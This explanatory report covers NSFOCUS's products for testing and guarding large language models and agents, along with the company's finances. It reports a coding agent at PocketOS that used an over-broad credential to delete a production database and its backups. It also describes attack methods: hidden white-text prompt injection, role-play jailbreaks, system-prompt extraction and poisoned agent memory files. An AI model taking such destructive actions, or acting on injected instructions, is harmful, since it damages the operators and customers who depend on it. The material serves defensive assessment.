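# NSFOCUS products for assessing and protecting large-model applications

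## What is NSFOCUS, and what does it sell for large-model security?

NSFOCUS (绿盟科技) is a cybersecurity company based in Beijing. Its newer products include a range for organisations that run large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Some of these products test a model before release, others filter the inputs and outputs of a running model, and the latest supervise AI systems that take actions on their own. The usual Chinese term for large language models, 大模型 ("large model"), also covers similar generative systems.

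The company was founded in April 2000. According to a stockbroker's report, *新兴安全业务有望带来新的增长点，多个指标表明业务明显好转* (2020), its early products were intrusion detection and prevention systems, a vulnerability scanner, equipment against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it fails, and a web application firewall, which screens requests to a website. These products became its main source of income. The company's shares have traded on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growth companies, since 29 January 2014 under the code 300369, according to the unofficial stock-data page *NSFOCUS Technologies Group Co., Ltd*. The same page lists its web firewall as the Chinese market leader from 2010 to 2015. The older lines remain prominent, with two of the six latest items on NSFOCUS's English press list concerning the web firewall and DDoS protection. On 4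 December 2026 the company secretary told an investor that NSFOCUS offers more than 70 security products, according to 证券之星's *绿盟科技：以AI大模型技术为核心，围绕数据安全治理与可信数据空间两条主线* (2026).

Investors linked to the Chinese state have a say in the company. Its largest shareholder, however, is an individual, Shen Jiye (沈继业), who holds 9.90% of the shares, according to 绿盟科技's *关于第一大股东权益变动触及 1%及 5%整数倍的提示性公告* (2025). In July 2026, two investors tied to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned electronics and defence group, jointly nominated one candidate for the new board, and an electronics-industry fund in Tianjin nominated two more, according to 绿盟科技's *第五届董事会第八次临时会议决议公告* (2026). The 2020 broker's report forecast that the group's investment would help NSFOCUS win government customers, an area where it had been weak.

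### Basic terms

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The bank gives the underlying model standing instructions to keep to banking, be polite, and never disclose one customer's data to another.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. For example, a fraudster might upload a bank statement containing a line of white text on a white background that tells the chatbot to print what it knows about another account. A person wouldn't see the line, but the model reads it with the rest of the statement.

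A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid. For example, a customer could ask the bank's chatbot to play a crime-novel character who explains in usable detail how to launder cash.

A guardrail is software outside the model that inspects inputs and outputs and blocks or changes those that break a policy. At the bank, it could block a reply containing someone else's account number even after an attacker had manipulated the model, because the check runs independently of the model.

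An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools as well as producing text. The chatbot becomes an agent when the bank lets it freeze a card or make a transfer. A prominent example from 2026 is OpenClaw, which connects a language model to several messaging channels and gives it lasting memory and the ability to act. NSFOCUS's *OpenClaw Security Issues* recommended adding a guardrail to such systems.

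Agents make a model's errors more serious because they can carry out transactions as well as give answers. 金融界's *绿盟科技发布的两款AI智能体安全产品分别用于上线前安全评估与部署后运行防护* (2026), which the finance portal labels as AI-generated, gives the example of PocketOS, an American maker of car-rental software. In April 2026, an AI coding agent there was working on a problem in a test environment when it picked up an access credential with far too broad a scope. Without any attacker involved, it deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

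NSFOCUS concludes that customers must move from controlling what a model says to constraining what an agent does. Guo Guangzheng (郭光正), a product manager at the company, named three groups of risk in OpenClaw-type agents: weaknesses common to all their forms, weaknesses in "skills" (add-on packages that give an agent new abilities), and escapes from the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent's actions. The same 金融界 article lists deeper causes, including the difficulty of strictly separating instructions from data in a language model, and concludes that better algorithms alone are unlikely to remove them. If so, the bank needs some control outside the model however good the model becomes, which is also the commercial case for NSFOCUS's products.

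### Two product lines

NSFOCUS sells two kinds of "AI security". Its Fengyunwei (风云卫) brand uses AI to do security work, while its Qingfengwei (清风卫) brand secures AI systems themselves. The glossary of 绿盟科技's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), the company's half-year report, defines Fengyunwei as an "AI security capability platform" and Qingfengwei as an "AI security product series". The report's management discussion covers them under separate headings, one for AI that empowers security and one for the security of AI itself. A bank that runs a chatbot could use Fengyunwei to help its security staff sift alerts from firewalls and servers, and Qingfengwei to guard the chatbot.

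Fengyunwei works with ISOP, NSFOCUS's platform for running a security operations centre. In its half-year report, NSFOCUS (绿盟科技) says Fengyunwei handles more than 80% of security alerts without human help at telecom operators, and in finance has cut the time to deal with a threat by 72% and the rate of missed threats by 91%. The company gives no baseline or test method with these figures. They are about AI as a tool for defenders and don't measure how well NSFOCUS protects a chatbot.

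The company's own language model, NSFGPT, belongs mainly to the first line but is also used in the second. China Daily's *NSFocus harnesses AI to bolster network security* (2023) reported the launch of a security language model in September 2023, without using the name NSFGPT, and said it was meant to help with security operations, detection and response, and questions about cybersecurity. NSFOCUS's press release *Building a Full-Lifecycle Defense System for Large Language Model Security* (2025) says that NSFGPT assesses the meaning of text inside AI-UTM, a gateway for protecting other models, so customers who use the gateway also depend on NSFGPT.

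In July 2026 NSFOCUS released AI-PTS 2.0, a penetration-testing system that uses advanced large models, according to 财讯网's *绿盟科技发布2026半年报* (2026). Penetration testing means attacking a customer's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Because the names overlap, buyers can also confuse AI-PTS with the AI red-team agent in the next part of the range, which attacks AI applications rather than using AI to attack other systems.

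### The range for securing AI

Five named products or agents and a set of professional services make up the range.

| Product | Stage of a model's life | Job |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Scan | Training and fine-tuning, before release | Sends test prompts to a model; scans its files and software components |
| AI red-team agent (天元智衡, Tianyuan Zhiheng) | Before an AI application goes live | Assesses the application's security |
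| Professional services, chiefly AI red-teaming | Assessment, up to and including production clusters | Simulates attacks on a model and the systems around it |
| AI-GR (AI Security GuardRails) | In use | Checks prompts and generated content |
| AI-UTM (AI Unified Threat Management) | Deployment and use | Filters, limits and logs traffic at a gateway |
| AI-DR | After deployment | Protects agents at run time |

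NSFOCUS says its red-teaming service tries to bypass a model's protections and draw risky content out of it in a controlled setting. By the company's account, the service then tries to break through the isolation between parts of the infrastructure and even take over the production cluster, the group of machines that run the live model. For the bank, this last step would test whether an attacker could use a flaw in the chatbot to get into the bank's wider systems.

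Which products a customer needs depends on where its model runs. The 2025 release distinguishes organisations that deploy a model themselves from those that connect to a commercial one through an API or a website. The first group has to manage risks in training, deployment and application, and NSFOCUS advises them to assign responsibility for each by role. It advises the second group to put security policies in place quickly. The release does not mention it, but a bank that rents access to another company's model normally has no model files to scan, so AI-Scan's model-file scanning would be of no use to it, though a filter on the traffic would still work.

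NSFOCUS's product names vary by language, so a reader who follows only one language would get an incomplete catalogue. The 2025 English release lists AI-Scan, AI-UTM and NSFGPT but not Qingfengwei, Fengyunwei or AI-GR. The half-year report's glossary lists the two Chinese brands but none of the product names in Latin letters. The report's discussion of Qingfengwei also includes an "AI security all-in-one appliance" (AI 安全一体机), a name that does not appear in the English release. The name Tianyuan Zhiheng comes from the Chinese coverage of October 2026, which uses the Qingfengwei brand for AI-DR but not for the red-team agent. NSFOCUS's English press list has no entries between 22 September and 11 November 2026, so it does not cover the launch of those two products.

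NSFOCUS followed its 2023 security language model with its first posts on AI-Scan in February 2025. On 2 October 2025 it reported a recent product launch in Beijing, where it presented its large-model products as a cycle of assessment, protection and response. In that report, it assigned AI-Scan to assessment and AI-UTM to protection, but named no separate product for response. By mid-2026 the company was describing Qingfengwei as also covering monitoring and response. On 12 October 2026 it launched the red-team agent, for use before an AI application goes live, and AI-DR, for use afterwards. In a release dated 11 November 2026, it announced Smart Security 4.0, a company-wide strategy covering autonomous operations and resilience, which it describes as rebuilding its security capabilities around an "intelligence-native foundation". The announcement adds no named product to the range.

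### Commercial scale

On 2 December 2026 NSFOCUS told the stock exchange that its AI security business was still at an early stage. It issued the notice because its share price had jumped while investors were buying into AI security as a theme. Over 1 and 2 December the shares' closing gains exceeded the benchmark by a cumulative 30.36%, according to 金融界's *绿盟科技两日收盘涨幅偏离值累计30.36%，公告称AI安全业务尚处起步阶段* (2026), another article that the portal labels as AI-generated.

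财闻's *绿盟科技：AI安全相关业务产生的收入占公司营业收入的比例较小* (2026) reports that NSFOCUS described the Chinese AI security market as limited in size, with business models, standards and the timing of demand still taking shape. The company said its own AI security business was in a phase of continued investment, showcase projects and commercial validation, and depended on how long projects took and when customers accepted them. It said AI security made up a small share of its revenue and would have no major effect on current results. 格隆汇's *绿盟科技(300369.SZ)：AI安全业务目前尚处于起步阶段* (2026) reports that the company also warned of fast technical change and strong competition, and said it could not yet forecast its full-year results.

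The December notice is much less enthusiastic than the August half-year report, in which 绿盟科技 wrote that the same business had made the crucial leap from technical validation to commercial deployment at scale, across six sectors. The two accounts are compatible only if "at scale" means having customers in many industries, with modest sums from each. A half-year report presents the company to investors, while a notice after a price surge is meant to cool speculation and protects the company if the business disappoints. Only the December notice addresses the business's share of revenue, which it describes as "small".

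There is no published percentage for the "small" share of revenue that comes from AI security. According to 金融界, the accounts break revenue down into security products (44.57% in the first half of 2026) and security services (42.29%), without a separate line for AI security. The closest available figure is 117 million yuan of AI-security orders in the same half-year. That equals about 14% of the period's revenue of 812.6 million yuan, but it is not a revenue share, because orders become revenue only as NSFOCUS delivers the work, and some of these will count towards later periods. The orders cover both Qingfengwei and Fengyunwei's alert-sifting, and the company has not disclosed how much came from each.

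NSFOCUS estimates that telecom operators account for about 40% of its AI security business and financial firms for about 30%. The half-year report describes some of Qingfengwei's customers without naming them: a national financial-infrastructure institution, a provincial drug regulator, a large maker of solar inverters and an oilfield company. The results announcement carried by 财讯网 also reports contracts to protect large models and agents at a big state-owned bank and at leading city commercial banks. According to the announcement, AI-security orders from telecom operators grew by more than 300% from the year before. It doesn't give the starting amount, so the growth may be from a very small base.

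The parent business is much larger and has been losing money. *2026 年有望迎经营拐点* (郭 and 范, 2026), from the broker Huatai, puts 2025 revenue at 2,541 million yuan, up 7.78%, with a net loss of 45 million. For the first nine months of 2026, 金融界 reports revenue of about 1,298 million yuan, up 1.41%, and a net loss of about 183 million. The nine-month loss is a poorer guide to the full year than it seems, because these figures imply that around half of 2025's revenue came in the final quarter.

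The portal 金融界 reports that the research firm IDC expects Chinese spending on AI security to grow by more than 50% a year for five years, reaching 34 billion yuan in 2030. That implies a market of at most about 4.5 billion yuan at the start of the period. The portal also quotes Gao Zhengyang (高政扬), a researcher at Sushang Bank, who thinks NSFOCUS's existing customers and sales channels will help it sell AI products, but that its habit of delivering security as individual projects could slow the change.

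## How does AI-Scan test a model?

AI-Scan tests a model mostly by sending it questions and marking the answers. It also scans model files and software components. NSFOCUS installs the system beside the model, outside the path of live traffic, so a test needn't interrupt the service the public uses.

### Running an assessment

In July 2025 NSFOCUS published a walk-through of a content test. The user starts by entering the address of the model's API, the names of the vendor and the model, and an API key (the password that lets a program use the model). NSFOCUS says AI-Scan supports over 140 commercial and open-source models. It can also connect to any model that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

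If the bank from the earlier examples enters the address of the bare model, AI-Scan tests the model without the chatbot's standing instructions or any guardrail. The chatbot that customers use may behave differently from the model tested.

The user then picks a template, which determines which prompts AI-Scan sends. Four content templates follow the Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, and a separate template is for adversarial tests. The user can also set how long to wait for a connection, how many times to retry, and how fast to send prompts. Limiting the speed is useful because many commercial APIs cap the number of requests, and a burst of test prompts could slow down a model that is also serving customers.

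NSFOCUS lists three ways of judging the answers. Matching compares an answer with a stored correct one, which suits questions with a single right answer. "Intelligent evaluation", which apparently uses another language model, grades open-ended answers against a reference answer or written criteria. Refusal detection checks whether the model declined to answer.

All of these methods can make mistakes. Matching may mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, and a refusal detector may count an answer as a refusal when it opens with an apology and then supplies the forbidden content. A judging model can misread an answer. NSFOCUS doesn't name its judging model or report how often the model's verdicts agree with those of human markers.

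The finished report gives a pass rate for each subcategory. For each test case, it also includes the prompt, the model's answer, the reference answer, the verdict and the reason for it. The user can correct verdicts by hand and download the result. Manual correction is useful because some verdicts are likely to be wrong, but it also lets the organisation being tested change its own results. Anyone relying on an exported report should ask how many verdicts were changed, and why.

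Customers can also import their own questions as JSONL, JSON, CSV or Excel files. A factual question needs a standard answer, while an open-ended one needs either a standard answer or criteria for judging the response. The bank might import "What is the daily transfer limit?" with the correct figure, and a request for investment advice with a rule that the chatbot must not recommend a product. The bank may learn more about its chatbot from these questions than from the general library, but someone at the bank has to write them and keep the answers up to date.

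### Seven kinds of adversarial test

The adversarial template checks whether someone can trick or misuse the model. NSFOCUS sorts these tests into seven classes in another post from July 2025.

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model produces plausible content that is false, invented or unrelated to the input |
| Meta-prompt leakage | The model reveals the hidden instructions that its operator gave it |
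| Jailbreak | A user gets around the model's safety rules and obtains forbidden content |
| Role escape | A user gets a model with a set role, such as customer service, to abandon that role and its limits |
| Application vulnerability attack | An attacker exploits a flaw in the software around the model, for example to run code |
| Function abuse | A user turns the model's normal abilities to harmful ends, such as writing phishing emails |
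| Model inversion | An attacker queries the model repeatedly to work out private data from its training or inputs |

The classes overlap. NSFOCUS lists invented roles and invented scenarios as techniques for both jailbreaks and role escape, so the same failure could count as either. Not all the classes are attacks, since a model can hallucinate with no attacker present.

Prompt injection has no class of its own. The nearest techniques on the list, getting a model to ignore earlier instructions and hijacking the goal of a prompt, come under role escape. NSFOCUS describes role escape as something a user does to a model, so it is unclear whether the tests cover instructions hidden in a document, such as the white text in the fraudster's bank statement.

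### Files and components

AI-Scan searches model files in 15 formats, including .pb and h5, for malicious code. Some model file formats can hold program code as well as the model's numbers, and malicious code in such a file may run as soon as someone loads it. NSFOCUS's *Hidden Dangers of Security Threats in the Tide of DeepSeek* warns that attackers disguise models containing such code as normal projects on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and ModelScope, aiming to get into the computing clusters of people who download them.

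The company calls this risk a "backdoor". In AI security, the word can also mean behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model's weights and that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. A search for malicious code would not find that kind of backdoor, so a clean file scan is no evidence that the model lacks one.

The component scan checks the programs around the model for known vulnerabilities. NSFOCUS's examples include Ollama, which runs models on a customer's own machines, and Ray, which spreads computing work across many machines. If the bank were running an old version of Ray with a published flaw, an attacker might take over its machines without sending the chatbot a message. The scan can't find flaws that nobody has reported yet.

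### The OpenClaw scan

*Coming Soon*, an undated NSFOCUS post, announces a similar scan for the OpenClaw agent software and systems derived from it. NSFOCUS had already counted more than 33 OpenClaw entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and more than 288 OpenClaw security advisories on GitHub. The scan has four parts.

In the gateway check, AI-Scan searches an internet address or a range of addresses for OpenClaw services, identifies their versions and checks those versions against known vulnerabilities. It also looks for services that require no login or accept weak access tokens.

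The credential check searches configuration files, logs and caches for passwords and keys stored in plain text. At PocketOS, a search like this might have found the credential before the agent did, but it would not have limited the credential's permissions.

Agents of this type keep notes in files such as memory.md and soul.md and read them again later, so an attacker who slips an instruction into one can influence later tasks. AI-Scan looks for such instructions, even when they are hidden with encoding, invisible characters or look-alike letters. It applies fixed rules first, then has a language model analyse a summary stripped of identifying details. If the language model is unavailable, AI-Scan uses the rules alone. NSFOCUS says the language model reduces false alarms and catches unknown attacks, so AI-Scan should be worse at both without it.

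The company plans six layers of checks for Skills, the agent's add-on packages. They include a blacklist of more than 576 known malicious Skills, a search for fake names and excessive permission requests, and a scan of the code for dangerous functions.

It is unconfirmed whether the scan has shipped. NSFOCUS did not announce it in any of the six English press releases it listed for August to November 2026, but that list also omits the two products launched in October. In its half-year report, the company describes technology that vets Skills by running them in a sandbox, which goes beyond the six planned layers. According to the same report, the Qingfengwei range passed a China Academy of Information and Communications Technology test of protection for OpenClaw-type agents in April 2026. That test covered protection products, so it doesn't show whether customers can buy the AI-Scan feature.

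Partial substitutes are available in the meantime. NSFOCUS supplies a blacklist of high-risk Skills through its threat-intelligence service. In March 2026, two Beijing research bodies released Foresight ClawAudit, a free OpenClaw scanner. It runs more than 30 checks across eight types of security problem, according to Xinhua's *Beijing researchers release safety detection tool for OpenClaw* (2026).

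### The company's figures

NSFOCUS's numbers for AI-Scan don't always agree.

| Item | Figures given by NSFOCUS | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tests | 21 attack types; 22 subcategories | Both appear in the same product overview |
| Models | Over 140 models; over 140 "LLM evaluation standard frameworks" | A framework for evaluation isn't a model |
| Components | More than 450 scanned; over 100 mapped by its laboratory | The two may count different things |
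| Known vulnerabilities | More than 3,000 | No list |
| File formats | 15; "15+" | Minor |
| Test cases | Over 100,000 | No breakdown by type |
| Time | Under 30 minutes a task | No number of prompts per task |

The difference between 21 and 22 is trivial, but a buyer can't tell which is correct from the published list, because NSFOCUS names 19 techniques across the seven classes and ends two of the lists with "and more". The company also gives data poisoning as an example of the 21 attack methods, which is odd because an attacker poisons data before or during training, and prompts sent to a finished model can at best reveal the effects. These counts aren't useful for comparing products either, because each maker defines its own categories. NVIDIA, for example, counts over 120 vulnerability categories in garak, its free testing tool.

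The 140 "frameworks" first appear in a January 2026 release from NSFOCUS, six months after the walk-through that gave the figure as 140 models. "Frameworks" is most likely a slip in wording, since the release later mentions integrating new models quickly. The figure of over 100 components comes from June 2026, when NSFOCUS described its Xingyun Lab's research into how to recognise AI components and where attackers could strike them. This research goes deeper than looking up a version number, so the lower figure doesn't contradict the scanner's coverage of 450 components.

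Sending all 100,000 prompts in the library within the 30-minute limit would mean sending about 56 a second, and generating and judging an answer to each. Most commercial APIs would not allow that rate. A half-hour task therefore almost certainly uses a small part of the library, so the library's size is a poor measure of how thoroughly any one customer's model is tested.

### The test of Llama 3.3 before and after distillation

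On 19 February 2025, NSFOCUS published the only AI-Scan result available for named models. The company compared Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers. The distilled version was trained on R1's output to give it some of R1's reasoning ability.

NSFOCUS tested both versions on data leakage, content compliance, application security and resistance to adversarial attack. It reported that the distilled version resisted risks significantly better in almost every respect, and suggested that distillation may make a model more secure. The scores appear only in a chart. NSFOCUS didn't state how many prompts it used, what language they were in or how it judged the answers, so others can't repeat the test.

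Two independent studies of the same pair of models came out within weeks of each other. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used four public benchmarks with between 200 and 5,694 prompts each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the answers by stated criteria. The distilled model was less safe on all four benchmarks. China Unicom researchers Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested the pair in Chinese and reported their mixed results in full in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*.

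| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled version | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, general policy (Zhou and colleagues) | 52.9% | 46.0% | Llama |
| Safe answers, cyberattacks (Zhou and colleagues) | 27.1% | 22.3% | Llama |
| Safe answers, code execution (Zhou and colleagues) | 70.4% | 43.2% | Llama |
| Conversations without a phishing attempt (Zhou and colleagues) | 4.0% | 0.0% | Llama |
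| Risky content identified, Chinese (Zhang and colleagues) | 87.43% | 82.58% | Llama |
| Risky questions refused, Chinese (Zhang and colleagues) | 52.48% | 55.08% | Distilled |
| Harmful answers, Chinese (Zhang and colleagues) | 6.91% | 3.46% | Distilled |

NSFOCUS's result would fit the last two rows if its prompts were mostly Chinese and it mainly counted refusals and harmful answers. The result is harder to reconcile with the large drop on code execution, because NSFOCUS tested the pair on application security, among other areas. Without NSFOCUS's scores, there is no way to tell where the results disagree.

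The broader suggestion that distillation improves security has less support. Zhang and colleagues tested six models before and after distillation from R1, and four of them became worse at identifying risky content. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek made two smaller models in the series by fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples of R1's output, with no documented safety training for the distilled models. R1 itself had received safety training. A distilled model could therefore gain some of R1's caution while losing some of what its original developer had trained into it, which may explain the mixed results. The balance would depend on the subject and the language. Zhou and colleagues likewise suspect that the fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safety training.

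### The IDC evaluation

The market-research firm IDC included NSFOCUS in an October 2025 evaluation of Chinese vendors of platforms for assessing large-model security. NSFOCUS says IDC considered model security, data security, content security, application security, adaptation to particular industries, and unified management. In its announcement, the company says it "exceeded the requirements across all evaluation dimensions", but doesn't give the requirements, its scores or the other vendors' names.

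IDC's inclusion of NSFOCUS shows that it considered the company a relevant supplier with a product in this category, but it isn't evidence of how many unsafe answers AI-Scan catches or how many harmless ones it flags by mistake.

A second IDC report, from October 2026, is even less relevant to AI-Scan because it covers the use of AI in security work. It names NSFOCUS as a recommended vendor for 12 of 24 technologies, but 新浪科技's *绿盟科技入选 IDC 24 项 AI 赋能安全技术路线图，12 项技术入围，居安全厂商首位* (2026), an article otherwise very favourable to the company, explains that IDC was placing technologies on an adoption curve, not scoring products.

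### Fixed questions and red teams

Even an accurate marking system can only mark answers to the questions in its library. In July 2026, the data company Dongbi (东壁科技数据) and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published an evaluation of 38 Chinese and foreign models using 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Direct requests for harmful content succeeded 7.6% of the time, according to 科学网's *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (2026). When the testers disguised their requests, the success rate rose to 26.5–53.8%, depending on the method. With the most effective disguise, 21 models refused fewer than half of the requests.

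A model could therefore look very safe or quite unsafe depending on how many of the test questions were disguised, so the mix of AI-Scan's 100,000 cases matters more than their number. The evaluators also concluded that a static test can't reflect real risk for long, because attack methods and models both change quickly. They recommended continuous red-teaming and repeated tests. If the bank's model passed in March and its supplier updated it in June, the pass would be weak evidence that the updated model was safe.

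NSFOCUS's *Securing the AI Revolution* places the company's human red-teaming service in the same stage as the scanner, before deployment. Human testers can invent attacks that no library contains and follow up on attacks that partly succeed, but their results are harder to compare from one test to the next. NVIDIA makes the same distinction, describing red-teaming as exploration that complements automated tests.

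Tianyuan Zhiheng, the red-team agent of October 2026, seems meant to automate part of this work. 新浪科技 reports that IDC describes such agents as pursuing an attacker's final goal and continually deciding what to try next. Such an agent, if aimed at the bank's chatbot, might obtain the hidden instructions, learn from them which tools the chatbot can use, and then try to trigger a transfer.

It is unclear how far NSFOCUS's agent works this way. Guo Guangzheng, the company's product manager, told reporters at the launch that AI red-teaming finds risks through "engineered, deterministic" adversarial tests. Deterministic tests are easier to repeat and audit, but the more closely an agent follows a set procedure, the more it shares the weakness of a fixed question bank. The launch coverage contains no results from the agent and no comparison with AI-Scan or human testers.

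## How do the guardrail and gateway products protect a running application?

NSFOCUS has three products for systems already in use. AI-GR checks the text going into and out of a model. AI-UTM also checks text and adds controls on access, web traffic and computing resources. AI-DR is for agents, whose actions are the main concern.

NSFOCUS says AI-GR checks prompts and generated content for compliance problems, discrimination, misinformation, hallucinations and attacks. Hallucinations are especially hard for a filter to catch. A guardrail can detect that a bank's chatbot has quoted the wrong mortgage rate only if it has access to the right one, and NSFOCUS doesn't explain what AI-GR compares answers with.

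In the same January 2026 release, the company describes AI-UTM as a "lightweight solution" for AI computing appliances and says it adds identity and application security to the checks on content and data. The company doesn't say whether AI-UTM contains AI-GR's checking software or has its own, so a bank considering both products may want to ask whether it would pay twice for the same check.

### One request through three filters

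NSFOCUS says AI-UTM's content filter has three levels: words, meaning and context. The company gives no worked example, but one might begin with a customer asking the bank's chatbot, "I'm helping my mother with her bills. Can you read me her last five payments?"

AI-UTM compares the message with a list of more than 300,000 sensitive words. This message probably contains none of them, so it passes. A word list is quick and predictable, but it can miss a forbidden request phrased in ordinary language and block a harmless one that contains a listed word.

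NSFGPT, the company's own language model, then analyses the message's meaning. NSFOCUS says this step identifies "variant" illegal content, which presumably means forbidden material that has been reworded or disguised. NSFGPT might classify the customer's message as a request for another person's data, or it might let the message through, since some people have authority over a parent's account.

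The last filter takes in up to 128K tokens of the earlier conversation. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about the length of a novel, far more than most bank chats would need. If the customer had asked ten minutes earlier how to stop his mother receiving text alerts about her account, the request for her payments would look much more suspicious.

The meaning and context filters may both rely on NSFGPT, in which case a blind spot in that model could affect both. In a June 2026 release, NSFOCUS says that NSFGPT also audits the context of multi-turn conversations.

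In October 2025 NSFOCUS claimed that its whole three-level system responds in milliseconds, and its undated product overview makes the same claim for AI-UTM as a whole. Looking up words is very fast, but a language model normally takes longer to process a conversation. Neither page gives a measured delay, so the bank would have to measure it with its own traffic.

AI-UTM can check an answer while the model is still producing it, which NSFOCUS calls streaming detection. The customer doesn't have to wait for the complete answer, but may read the beginning before the gateway detects a problem later on. Holding back a few sentences would reduce that risk but add some delay.

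The customer's settings determine what happens after a match. NSFOCUS says its AI application security platform supports separate blocking and alerting rules for different business lines and levels of sensitivity. The bank could block a doubtful request in the public chatbot but only raise an alert when an employee makes the same request in an internal tool.

### Other controls at the gateway

AI-UTM can restrict how a model treats a prompt, which NSFOCUS calls "prompt word reinforcement". The customer sets policies that limit the context of instructions passed to the model. NSFOCUS doesn't give an example of a policy, but one at the bank might mark each customer message as a question with no authority to change the chatbot's rules. The model could still ignore that marking, whereas it never receives a message that the gateway has blocked.

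The data-leak function searches text and pictures for sensitive information, so it should be able to find a card number in a photograph as well as in a typed message. In its general security advice, NSFOCUS recommends intercepting such data or masking it, for example by showing only the last four digits of an account number. Customers are entitled to see their own account numbers, so the gateway needs information about who is asking and whose account it is to distinguish a leak from a legitimate request.

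AI-UTM also blocks attacks on the ordinary web software around a model. NSFOCUS names three:

- SQL injection: an attacker slips database commands into something like a search box.
- Cross-site scripting (XSS): an attacker plants code that runs in another visitor's browser.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): an attacker gets the bank's server to fetch something that the attacker couldn't reach directly.

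An attacker can do all of these without fooling the language model. Defending against them is close to NSFOCUS's long-standing web firewall business, so it may well be the most mature part of AI-UTM.

AI-UTM allocates computing resources by three priority levels: guaranteed, ordinary and restricted. The bank might guarantee capacity for its customer chatbot, give staff tools ordinary priority and restrict anonymous visitors. NSFOCUS says the product also uses predictive algorithms to stop token exhaustion attacks, in which someone floods a model with work to run up costs or leave too little capacity for other users. If the bank rents its model from another company, AI-UTM can limit the bank's own requests but presumably can't reserve capacity on the supplier's machines.

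Finally, AI-UTM logs the inputs and outputs of agent applications and model APIs. If a customer complains, the bank could use the logs to see what the customer asked and what the chatbot answered. The logs may contain a lot of private information, so the bank has to control who can read them. NSFOCUS says its platform has role-based access control, which gives staff permissions according to their jobs.

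### Two places to put the gateway

AI-UTM can be deployed in front of the model's API or in front of the business application that uses the model. NSFOCUS lists somewhat different functions for each position. The last row of the table is an inference from the gateway's position.

| | In front of the model's API | In front of the business application |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in both places | Content checks, protection against prompt attacks and attacks on computing power | The same |
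| Functions listed for one place only | Hiding the API's real address; controlling keys and tokens | Preventing data leaks |
| Audit logs | Conversations by agent | Conversations by user |
| What the gateway can probably see | The full prompt that the application sends, and the model's raw answer | The customer's message, the final reply and ordinary web requests |

A gateway's position affects how it would find the white-text instruction in the fraudster's bank statement. A gateway in front of the API would receive the text in the prompt, after the chatbot had extracted it from the file. A gateway in front of the application would receive the upload itself, and would have to open and read the file to find the instruction.

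However, a gateway at the API may be unable to identify the customer behind a request, because the chatbot may use one key for everybody. That would be consistent with NSFOCUS's distinction between logs by agent and logs by user. A shared key would also make it harder to decide at the API whether a customer is entitled to the data in an answer. The bank could use both positions but would have two sets of rules and alerts to manage.

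NSFOCUS also offers a choice between inline and mirror deployment for its AI security platform. An inline gateway handles the live traffic and can stop a message. A mirrored one receives a copy, so it can raise an alert but normally can't stop the original in time. Mirroring would let the bank see how many false alarms the rules cause before letting them block real customers.

An inline gateway can fail. NSFOCUS claims availability of at least 99.9% when several AI-UTM units run as a cluster, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. The company doesn't specify in its overview whether traffic stops during a failure or continues without protection. A bank would probably accept a short chatbot outage, but a hospital might prefer to keep a system its doctors rely on running unprotected.

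### Turning test results into rules

NSFOCUS says customers can feed the risks that AI-Scan finds into AI-UTM, which then generates protection policies, a process it calls a closed loop. For example, if a test showed that the chatbot would give investment advice when a customer asked for it as a story, AI-UTM could receive a rule against such requests.

It is hard to decide how broad the rule should be. A rule that blocks only the exact test prompt would miss slight variations of it, and one that blocks all stories about investing would frustrate customers with legitimate requests. NSFOCUS doesn't say how AI-UTM sets the rule's breadth or whether a person must approve the rule.

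The loop also needs a second test to check that the new rule works. AI-Scan tests whatever API address the user enters, so the bank could probably enter the gateway's address to test the model and AI-UTM together. At the same time, it could run ordinary customer questions and count how many the gateway now blocks.

NSFOCUS also lists "LLM security assessment" as one of AI-UTM's four core capabilities. It doesn't explain how this differs from AI-Scan, so it's unclear whether a customer needs both products to get the loop.

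### Finding and controlling agents

A gateway can protect only the traffic that passes through it. NSFOCUS reports that some customers worry about employees who have installed OpenClaw, the agent software, without permission. These customers don't know where the installations are. Others have approved OpenClaw but want to know which outside services it contacts.

NSFOCUS says ordinary traffic monitoring has trouble spotting OpenClaw because its connections look like normal encrypted web traffic. Checking for its default port, the numbered channel on which it accepts connections, is also unreliable because users can easily change it. AI-UTM instead scans the internal network for machines that run such agents, so the bank can cut unapproved installations off from the network and track the approved ones. NSFOCUS calls the identification accurate but gives no detection rate and doesn't explain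 how the scan recognises an agent. AI-Scan's announced OpenClaw scan would also search for installations.

NSFOCUS pairs AI-UTM with its firewall, which checks an agent's connections for malicious web addresses, intrusion attempts and viruses. The company doesn't say whether the firewall decrypts the traffic. Without decryption, the firewall can still identify where an agent connects, but it is much less able to detect a virus or a stolen document.

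A firewall also offers limited protection when an agent misuses a service it has permission to use. The PocketOS agent used a working credential to delete the company's data, and no malicious website or virus was involved. A filter for offensive text or prompt injection probably wouldn't have caught it either. 中华网's *驭智·HARNESS 以智慧安全重构攻防新秩序* (2026) reports that Zhang Yunyong (张云勇) of the telecom operator China Unicom, speaking at NSFOCUS's October 2026 conference, described the new task as preventing authorised systems from doing harm.

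AI-DR is NSFOCUS's product for constraining what an agent does. According to 金融界, this is harder than controlling what a model says because an agent chooses its own route to a goal and may take a step nobody planned a check for. Traditional software usually follows a planned process, so security staff can put permission checks, approvals and audits at the important steps.

At the bank, controlling actions could mean checking every transfer the chatbot attempts, whatever the cause. The rules might allow transfers between a customer's own accounts, require the customer's confirmation for payments to anyone else, and forbid changes to the transfer limit. They would apply even if the chatbot gave a convincing reason for breaking them.

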